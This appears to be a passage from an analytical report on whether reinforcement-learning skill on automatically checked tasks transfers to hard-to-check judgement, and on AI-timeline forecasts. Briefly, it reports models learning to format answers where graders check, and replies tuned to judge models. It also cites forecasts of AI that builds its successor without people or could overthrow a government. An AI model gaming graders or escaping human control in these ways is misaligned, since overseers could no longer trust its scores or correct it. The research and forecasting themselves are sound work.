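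That requires results, and a widely used model can provide them from far more cases than any single person could. Detecting a two-point improvement takes nearly 20,000 cases, by the earlier calculation for election campaigns. If a model advised 20,000 clinics on how to keep their patients, its developer could test one approach in half of them and have enough results within six months, provided the clinics agreed to the experiment and shared their attendance figures. The next experiment would take another six months, however much computing power the developer had.

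## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

A developer who could teach a model to plan only from clinics' results would get one round of results every six months. Progress could be much faster if the model learned to plan on tasks that a program scores in seconds and the skill carried over to clinics, which researchers call transfer. Forecasts of progress on hard-to-check work depend more on the amount of transfer than on any other quantity, because developers can create almost as much checkable practice as they want.

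### Measuring transfer

The simplest measure is a transfer ratio:

T = gain on untrained hard-to-check tasks / gain on trained checkable tasks

Suppose that training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score from 80% to 90%, and that the share of its plans for clinics that experts accept rises from 20% to 25%, though it never trained on plans. T, the gain on plans divided by the gain on mathematics, is then 5 / 10 = 0.5. If models keep gaining 10 points a year on ever harder checkable tests, and the ratio holds, experts will accept half of the plans after another five years. If T were 0.1, reaching half would take 25 years.

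Unfortunately, the ratio depends heavily on how one measures a gain:

| Measure of gain | Mathematics | Clinic plans | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Relative to the starting score | 12.5% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Logarithm of the odds of success | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measure carry-over with a Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. One copy, which learned by imitating another model's solutions, got an index of 741.5% on other kinds of reasoning. Nearly all of this comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Scores fell on two of the other three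 tests. The index was also high because the copy's mathematics scores had improved by only 18% on average.

Very low starting scores are another problem, because they may reflect how the model formats its answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 13% to 65% after training on a different mathematical task, partly because the model learned to put its answer where the grader checks for it.

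### The case for broad transfer

According to Dwarkesh Patel, AI companies are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will become a general problem-solver. Repairing a program, reconciling accounts and booking a trip differ in content, but they all require a model to divide up a goal, keep track of what it has done, notice when something has gone wrong and try another way. The more varied the tasks, the more training should favour habits that earn rewards nearly everywhere, such as checking a result before building on it, over tricks that work only in one accounting program. Those habits would also help with a plan that no program can score.

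Dario Amodei bases the same expectation on the history of pretraining. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalls that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and could do some tasks it had not been trained to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says that "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already visible, but gives no measurements. He also accepts that this generalization might remain incomplete.

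One weakness of the analogy is that GPT-2's training covered hard-to-check subjects directly, because web pages include campaign plans, novels and medical advice. RL on checkable tasks leaves those subjects out, however many environments a company builds. GPT-2 shows that variety in training helps, but not that a variety of checkable tasks is enough to improve a model at hard-to-check ones.

### Patel's objections

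Patel's main objections are that much real work allows no repeated practice and that models learn too little from each example. In the interview with Amodei, Patel also asks why companies pay for environments that teach models to use Slack if models are about to become good at learning on the job. Amodei replies that Anthropic wants a variety of environments to help models generalise, and does not aim to teach every skill separately. Patel also points out that people become good at things without getting a verifiable reward, so the emphasis on verification suggests to him that models generalise less well than people do.

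Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies environments, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens, but that "there are fundamental limitations." He also saw different companies' models diverging as each company chose different work to train on. Strong transfer should make the models more alike, since each would improve at the tasks the others were trained on. However, Scale AI has a commercial interest in this view, because it would sell fewer environments if a small number were enough.

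Patel finds a further hint in Amodei's explanation of why models get worse when the context is long. If a company trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on long ones, Amodei said, "maybe you get these degradations." Patel takes this to mean that skill at short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. If so, he argues, practice at office tasks would hardly prepare a model to build a business from nothing.

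The remark only weakly supports that conclusion. A task can need a long context without much planning, such as finding one clause in a 900-page contract, and a chess endgame needs a great deal of planning with little context. Amodei was also suggesting a possible cause of a partial decline, and a company might reduce that decline by training on longer contexts. Elsewhere in the interview he says that models learn very well within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the practical work of running the models. Patel concedes that he may be "reading too much into it".

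Experiments on length are better evidence, and their results are mixed:

- In *CrossEnv* (2026), models practised office-style tasks that took at most 14 calls to software tools, then attempted tasks that took 16 to 28. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights improved on the longer tasks, but a model with 1.7 billion declined on them late in training.
- *h1* (2025) describes training on short problems joined into longer and longer chains. The model became better at long problems and also at much harder tasks of other kinds.
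- *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports that a model with 30 billion weights, trained only on short tasks, struggled with longer versions. It often did better inside software that keeps part of the material outside the context.
- In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), ordinary RL on coding tasks brought little improvement on some unfamiliar tests with long contexts, and lowered scores on others.

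Practice on short tasks can help with longer ones, at least in some models. But the *CrossEnv* result covers only a doubling of length, and the jump from an afternoon's work to running a business is far larger.

### From mathematics to general requests

A fair way to test transfer is to train copies of the same model on different tasks and change as little else as possible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave each copy 5,000 prompts. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and another on open-ended requests, with preference rewards like DeepSeek's. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 10,000 prompts in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They rewarded open-ended replies based on key words and stylistic features from a good reference answer.

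The last column below shows the gain from training on mathematics alone as a percentage of the gain from direct training. For the first row, this is (29.9 − 4.3) / (61.2 − 4.3) = 45%.

| Model and test of general requests | Before RL | After mathematics | After open-ended requests | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 4 billion weights, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
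| The same model, Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Yin and colleagues, 8 billion weights, AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| The same model, Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 3 billion weights, average of five tests | 9.6 | 22.6 | 31.1 | 60% |

Practising mathematics made these models much better at answering general requests. Some of the gain probably came from learning to give complete, orderly answers, because the starting models had been pretrained but had not had the usual training in following instructions. DeepSeek's model could already converse when its RL for reasoning began, and its Arena-Hard score fell slightly during that stage. This suggests that a model that is already a good assistant will not improve as much.

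More practice on checkable tasks did not close the gap either. When Yin and colleagues trained the smaller model on questions with known answers from many subjects, instead of on mathematics, it scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval rather than 29.9. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many such questions, scored only 30.3. This small-scale test of the AI companies' bet is discouraging but not decisive, because answering a question in a single reply gives a model little practice at planning or recovering from mistakes.

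The tests are also imperfect measures of judgement. Both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to choose between two replies. When Yin and colleagues changed the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval scores fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for training on mathematics and from 61.2 to 21.9 for training on open-ended requests. The order stayed the same, but the sizes of the gains are not reliable. Training on predicted preferences may also teach a model to write replies that judge models prefer, which would make the transfer from mathematics look smaller than it is. None of the tests checks whether the advice in a reply works.

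Huan and colleagues tested a wider range of skills. RL on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's average mathematics score from 27.7% to 53.8% and its ACPBench planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. That is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, against 26.1 in mathematics, so T is 0.29. But more than half of the 7.5-point gain came from the conversation test, where the model had scored only 10% before RL. Without that test, T falls to 0.15. All of the tests have answer keys, so they show transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

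### From open-ended work back to checkable tasks

Yin and colleagues found nearly complete transfer in the other direction, from open-ended requests to mathematics. The 4-billion-weight model scored 71.6% on a set of mathematics problems before RL, 79.8% after practising mathematics and 79.2% after practising open-ended requests. It never saw a reference answer during the open-ended training. Most of the gain from that training appeared within the first 1,000 requests, which suggests that it mainly brought out mathematical ability the model already had. In a run as long as DeepSeek's, practising mathematics would probably have a much bigger advantage over practising open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues also found some transfer in this direction, as the average mathematics score rose from 46.1 to 49.8.

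In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether training with rubrics improves performance on checkable tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 complex requests, using a judge model to score the replies against around seven expert-written criteria per request. They then tested it on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, such as a rule about punctuation. The pass rate rose or stayed level for eight of nine types of instruction, with the largest gain, 4.5 points, in punctuation. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so chance could easily explain it. Both the training and the test concern following instructions, so even a clear gain would have shown transfer only between similar tasks.

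### When training makes other skills worse

Training on checkable tasks can also make a model worse at other tasks. The copies of Qwen3-14B that learned mathematics by imitation lost much of their ability elsewhere. Huan and colleagues report that one copy's share of instructions followed on IFEval fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score on a test of spotting false statements fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. RL on the same problems slightly raised both scores. RL reinforces answers that the model itself produces, so it changes the model less than copying another model's solutions does. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other fields.

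RL can do damage too. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were a web shop, a search engine, a household, a game about crafting objects and a grid world in which an agent follows instructions. The average results were:

| Weights in the model | Gain where the agent trained | Gain in the other environments | Transfer ratio |
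|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.7 points | 3.3 points | 0.07 |
| 7 billion | 41.5 points | 3.4 points | 0.08 |

The results behind the averages varied widely. Training on the search engine raised the 7-billion-weight model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent had learned to write better queries and pick out the relevant parts of long results. Training in the grid world lowered the web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

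The remaining mistakes are also evidence against the idea that practice teaches a model to recover from errors. In every setting, more than 10% of the failures involved an agent that kept its first belief without checking it. One agent trained in the household environment kept repeating nearly the same search and getting the same useless results. These models are small and old, and each was trained in a single environment, so larger models trained in thousands of environments may do much better. But all five environments have automatic scores, and transfer to tasks without them is presumably harder.

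Developers may be able to raise today's transfer ratios by designing better training environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents carried over more skill from environments that demanded complex planning and showed them a lot of information. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the agent's observations consistently improved transfer, perhaps because the agent had to learn what to ignore. Developers can do this with little effort in almost any environment.

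The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained their smaller model on open-ended requests and then on mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 during the mathematics training. A company that keeps training a model on checkable tasks may therefore have to keep training it on open-ended tasks too, so that it doesn't get worse at them.

### Where taste comes from

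In his spring essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks taste and judgement lag because models get taste mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and it does not currently carry over well between fields. Where developers cannot do much RL, taste would improve only as fast as pretraining does, which he puts at "maybe 2-3x slower" than AI progress overall. If he is right, a year of overall progress would bring only four to six months' worth of progress in the kind of judgement a hospital manager needs. He also thought that pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which would shrink the difference.

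This is Greenblatt's judgement from working with the models, and he presents it as one possible story. Some research fits it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of practice environments, reports that training on mathematics, code and science transfers strongly, and attributes this to the large amount of pretraining text about those subjects. It reports little benefit from training on abstract logic, which is rarer in that text. If RL mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, it cannot create taste in a field that the pretraining text covers poorly.

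*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether RL does more than make a model's existing skill more reliable. Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after RL. If the original model can solve as many problems given enough attempts, RL has only made existing skill more reliable. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) cites several studies with this result, and finds that RL can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve, because reinforcing early successes makes the model worse at other problems. However, *h1* reports that RL produced ways of reasoning that the original model did not show even in a very large number of attempts. Yin and colleagues' models also did better than the original on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32.

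A laboratory could test Greenblatt's explanation with two pretrained models, one a generation newer than the other. It would train one copy of each as usual and another with a lot of extra RL on code. Experts would then compare all four models' plans for clinics without knowing which model wrote them. If Greenblatt is right, newer pretraining will improve the plans substantially and the extra RL on code will barely help. A fifth copy, trained with expert ratings of clinic plans, should improve much more than the copies trained on code. Repeating the comparison over several generations would also show whether taste improves two to three times more slowly.

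### How much extra practice transfer costs

Weak transfer might matter little if models could get enough extra practice on checkable tasks to make up for it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Pfau guesses that learning a hard-to-check skill through a neighbouring checkable one takes 3 to 10 times as many samples as training on it directly. His example is learning to compare the clarity of two proofs by solving more olympiad problems. If 2,000 direct comparisons were enough, a model would need 6,000 to 20,000 olympiad problems to learn the same skill. Pfau offers no data for the guess, and he says that the factor isn't constant, because returns diminish, and that some fields may well need training of their own.

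The results of Yin and colleagues allow a rough check of Pfau's range on a different pair of skills. Their smaller model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 open-ended requests and 29.9 after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics training used five times as many prompts and four times as many attempts for a slightly lower score, which is consistent with that range. But 5,000 open-ended requests raised the score to 61.2, while General-Reasoner-4B scored only 30.3 after training on 230,000 checkable questions, 46 times as many. A factor of 3 to 10 may therefore hold for early gains but not for later ones, which matter more for expert work.

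Testing Pfau's example would require two copies of one model and a few thousand pairs of proofs that mathematicians had compared for clarity. One copy would train on those comparisons and the other on olympiad problems, and researchers would test both on new pairs after each doubling of the training data. If the olympiad copy kept reaching the other's accuracy with 3 to 10 times as many samples, more computing power could substitute for expert labels. If its accuracy levelled off below the other's, more olympiad practice would not close the gap, and the developer would have to pay mathematicians for comparisons.

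## Turning the evidence into a date

Better judges, new practice environments and stronger transfer would all affect a forecast in the same way, by raising the rate at which models improve at a hard-to-check skill. The simplest rule for turning that rate into a date is:

years needed = remaining gap / (yearly improvement × speed-up of research)

The gap is how much the models still have to improve. The yearly improvement is how much they improved in a typical year before AI helped much with AI research, and the speed-up is how many times faster they improve now. Forecasters often measure the gap in standard deviations of human ability. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average member of a profession is better than about 84% of the profession, and someone two standard deviations above is better than about 98%.

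Suppose models choose research projects as well as an average researcher and need to become one standard deviation better, and that research now moves twice as fast as it used to. If models used to gain 0.5 standard deviations a year, they need 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1 year. If they used to gain 3 a year, they need 1 / (3 × 2) = 1/6 of a year, or two months. Other speed-ups give these times:

| Yearly improvement | Speed-up of 1.3 | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 3 |
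|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 18 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 months | 2 months | 1.3 months |

The yearly improvement matters most here because its two values differ by a factor of six, while the speed-ups differ by a factor of 2.3.

The rule leaves out several things. For example, it holds the speed-up constant, although the speed-up should grow as models improve. If the gap is three standard deviations and models would improve by 0.5 standard deviations a year without the speed-up, a constant speed-up of 2 lets them close the gap in three years. If the speed-up starts at 2 and doubles every year, they close it in about 1.6 years.

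The rule also holds the yearly improvement constant, although progress may get harder near the top of the human range. Suppose the first half of a standard deviation takes six months and each further half takes 50% longer than the one before. A gap of two standard deviations then takes about four years to close instead of two. The rule also covers only one skill at a time and leaves out laws, pauses and delays in releasing a finished model.

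### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its forecasting model includes the feedback that the simple rule leaves out. In the model, progress means growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a method that gets the same result with a third as much, its effective compute grows sixfold.

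Three of the group's milestones matter here:

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

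Much of the work the first milestone requires can be checked. SAR also requires research taste, and TED-AI requires judgement in every other profession as well.

The forecasters first have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally based this on METR's time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) see two large weaknesses in that approach. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the date enormously.

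They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. Suppose engineers work three times as fast with AI, the remainder of 2 doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 33. The remainder has to grow from 2 to 32, which is four doublings, or two years. If the right target were an uplift of 129 instead, reaching it would take only one more year. A mistake about the target therefore has a limited effect on the date, as long as the doubling continues.

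In the model, automated coding then speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster and the later milestones arrive sooner. Research taste limits this speedup, because faster coding is less useful to a laboratory that tests the wrong ideas.

On 10 November 2026 the group published a forecast with much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect SAR to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Eli Lifland's median for SAR had previously been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

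Their biggest reason was a study published five days earlier, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get that figure is to take METR's measured rate of 1.9 times the old one and attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7. That speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

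The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it thinks they are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Its August update had hardly changed its dates. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their dates when important evidence arrives, but a revision of three years in three months also shows how much the result depends on the speed-up term. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives SAR in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50% and thinks many people should have moved their dates months earlier.

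### Two rates for two skills

Ron Bodkin published a variant of this model in November 2026. He divides progress into stages and separates two research skills, scaling up results and choosing measures that track real value. A team trying to improve a model's medical advice uses the first skill to raise the model's score on a health benchmark. It needs the second to notice that patients would benefit more from shorter answers, which the benchmark does not reward.

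Bodkin's date for TED-AI is June 2027 if models gain three standard deviations a year at choosing measures. If they gain only 0.5 a year and everything else stays the same, the date moves to February 2029.

The simple rule gives the same delay of 20 months for a gap of two standard deviations and a speed-up of 2, because models would close the gap in four months at the faster rate and in 24 months at the slower one. Bodkin's model has more parts, so these may not be his values, but they show that a modest gap in one skill can delay the date by more than a year and a half.

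The best evidence for a rate near 3 comes from TasteVal, where models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. Converting this to standard deviations requires knowing how much researchers differ. If a researcher one standard deviation better needs half the processor time for the same result, the recent trend amounts to 4 standard deviations a year, and the earlier trend, a doubling every 14 months, amounts to about 0.9. If that researcher needs a quarter of the processor time, the figures are 2 and 0.4.

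TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score to raise, so it mostly tests how well the model scales up results. Designing AI evaluations is closer to choosing measures. METR found that none of the models' evaluation designs were useful, but this covers only their present level, so it doesn't show how fast they are improving. TASTE is too small to establish a rate of improvement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports treating the two skills separately. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. This too is evidence about the current level of ability. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its models, although reporting a weakness does little to promote them.

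Ryan Greenblatt's impression is that taste improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall, which suggests a rate between Bodkin's two. If AI overall improves by three standard deviations a year, taste would improve by 1 to 1.5. With the same gap and speed-up as before, models would need 8 to 12 months to close the gap instead of four, which would delay TED-AI from June 2027 to somewhere between October 2027 and February 2028.

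Neither of Bodkin's rates is based on direct measurement. For choosing measures, the slower rate of 0.5 is no better established than 1 or 1.5, even though the fast growth comes from tests of a different skill. METR could narrow the range by asking people and each new generation of models to design evaluations, then having experts rate the designs without knowing who produced them. The spread of the human ratings would give the standard deviation, and the change in the models' ratings from one generation to the next would give the rate.

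### How much research has sped up

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to estimate the speed-up. Its staff saw test scores of unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, headcount and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

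The result depends on choices in the analysis. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later growth. For example, if the true rate before October 2025 was 20 points a year, the speed-up would be only 29 / 20 = 1.45. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

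METR's staff estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. They only guess that AI now causes about 80% of it, and they think other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. A forecaster needs the total speed-up to estimate next year's progress, but only the part caused by AI should grow automatically as models improve.

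Employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. In a separate survey in May (METR, 2026), people reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

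Outsiders cannot check much of the study because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the evidence for ruling out training compute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the models. The estimate of the growth rate is easier to trust than the 80%, because METR could publish the test results behind it.

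The main problem with applying the index to hard-to-check work is that most of its tests have clear goals and results that a program can check. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, says it is less sure how the acceleration affects broader ones, and lists the focus on checkable tasks as a reason its estimate may be too high. If progress in judgement has not sped up, the simple rule should use a speed-up of 1, and closing a gap of one standard deviation at 0.5 a year takes two years instead of one. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw some evidence that the index has understated growth in real-world effects.

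### When the slowest work sets the pace

Even very fast models may speed up research only modestly if some of the work stays slow. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part becomes 10 times as fast | That part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
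| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

If judgement takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, research can never go more than five times as fast. Once AI has made everything else ten times as fast, judgement takes up 71% of the remaining time, so further improvements in coding help little. The formula also shows how large individual gains could be consistent with METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

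The formula is too pessimistic if researchers can replace slow work with more of the fast kind. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of a model's does. A model that tests five times as many ideas will find as many good ones as the researcher, even if its judgement doesn't improve. This works for small experiments but not for a training run that takes a month of a company's computing power.

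Anthropic's code output gives some indication of how strict the limit is. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. Readers of Kwa's essay point out that if half of researchers' time went to other work that nobody could speed up or skip, useful code could at most double. So either the limit is looser than that, or much of the extra code adds little to the research.

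*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, summarises the wider dispute. Ramez Naam argues that each further gain will need far more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that AI ideas are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models advanced very quickly by persistently making many fairly easy discoveries.

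Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's study is evidence against that, at least at Anthropic, but it does not refute the argument about rising costs. METR saw no limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the limits changed several times during the study.

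The slowest skill matters even more for TED-AI, because that milestone requires AI to match experts at virtually everything. If it depended on 20 skills, each with an independent 90% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028, the chance that all 20 would be good enough by then would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Skills tend to improve together, which raises the combined chance, but it can't be higher than the chance for the least likely skill. A forecast for a particular job, such as running a hospital, has to consider only the skills used in that job.

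### Why medians cannot be subtracted

Forecasters usually summarise their beliefs about when a milestone will be reached by giving a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. The median wait between two milestones can differ from the gap between their median dates. Greenblatt gives an example in which the median dates are 3.5 years apart but the median wait is only about 1.75 years.

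An invented case with the same figures shows how this can happen. The first milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so its median is 10 years away. Whenever it arrives, the second follows after 1, 1.75 or 7.75 years, with equal probability. The median wait is therefore 1.75 years. The chance that the second milestone arrives within 13.5 years is:

| Wait | The first milestone must arrive within | Chance |
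|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 years | 62.5% |
| 1.75 years | 11.75 years | 58.75% |
| 7.75 years | 5.75 years | 28.75% |
| Average | | 50% |

The second median is 13.5 years away, 3.5 years after the first. Occasional long waits push the second median back but don't affect the median wait. In this case, the difference between the medians equals the average wait. Subtracting the medians would give the median wait if later first milestones always came with longer waits.

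Medians of 2028 for automated AI research and 2032 for expert-level judgement in every field don't imply that society will have four years between them to prepare. The forecaster has to estimate the wait directly, preferably for different arrival dates of the first milestone, because whatever makes that milestone come early may also shorten the wait.

### Errors to look for in a forecast

Some errors are easy to spot once a forecast shows its inputs:

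- **Counting the speed-up twice.** TasteVal's fast trend began in December 2025, after Anthropic's research had sped up. A forecaster who takes a rate of 3 from such a period and multiplies it by 2 gets two months for a gap of one standard deviation, when the data imply four.
- **Putting workers' productivity in place of progress.** An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast does not make models improve 12 times as fast.
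- **Averaging rates instead of times.** With a gap of two standard deviations and a speed-up of 2, Bodkin's two rates give 4 and 24 months. If both are equally likely, the average wait is 14 months. Using the average rate of 1.75 gives only seven.
- **Dropping the conditions.** Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic's own chief executive called for one in September. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, none with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 42%.
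- **Treating agreement as independent evidence.** Several forecasters moved their dates after reading the same METR study. If its estimate is wrong, they are probably wrong together.
- **Confusing a laboratory's model with a product.** METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. A hospital can't use a model on the day a laboratory finishes training it, and may need months more to find out whether its advice is any good.

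## Comparing the published forecasts

Published forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to the mid-2030s. Forecasters disagree about how fast models will improve, but their dates also differ because they are predicting different milestones.

Ryan Greenblatt's spring essay for Redwood Research gives both his own dates and Ajeya Cotra's. One of his milestones is AI R&D parity, an idea Cotra devised. It is the point at which the leading AI company would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 (Shapira, 2026, *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*). According to The Decoder, Clark means an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement.

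Andrej Karpathy's forecast dates from October 2025, shortly before coding agents became much better. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how Karpathy then changed his mind about these agents. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can.) Other forecasts followed METR's study of Anthropic on 5 November. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate, gave one in an interview that thezvi (2026) summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a new date from Patel.

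| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast and conditions | What it assumes or implies about hard-to-check work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI agents that really work | About ten years away | Creative and strategic work lags behind checkable work |
| Amodei, early 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years | Skill carries over from checkable tasks, though perhaps not completely |
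| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI R&D parity | 30% by the end of 2028 and 50% by early 2031, without aggressive policies to slow AI | Taste improves substantially more slowly than general ability |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | TED-AI | 50% by about mid-2034, on the same condition | The same |
| Cotra, spring 2026 | Nearly the same as AI R&D parity | 50% by early 2030 | Models are still worse than people at research judgement and creativity |
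| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 | AI can make every research decision itself |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR and TED-AI | SAR in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Research taste is the main remaining limit |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows development | Such a system would learn well from real-world experience |
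| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | No field stays out of reach for lack of automated scores |

### How much judgement each milestone needs

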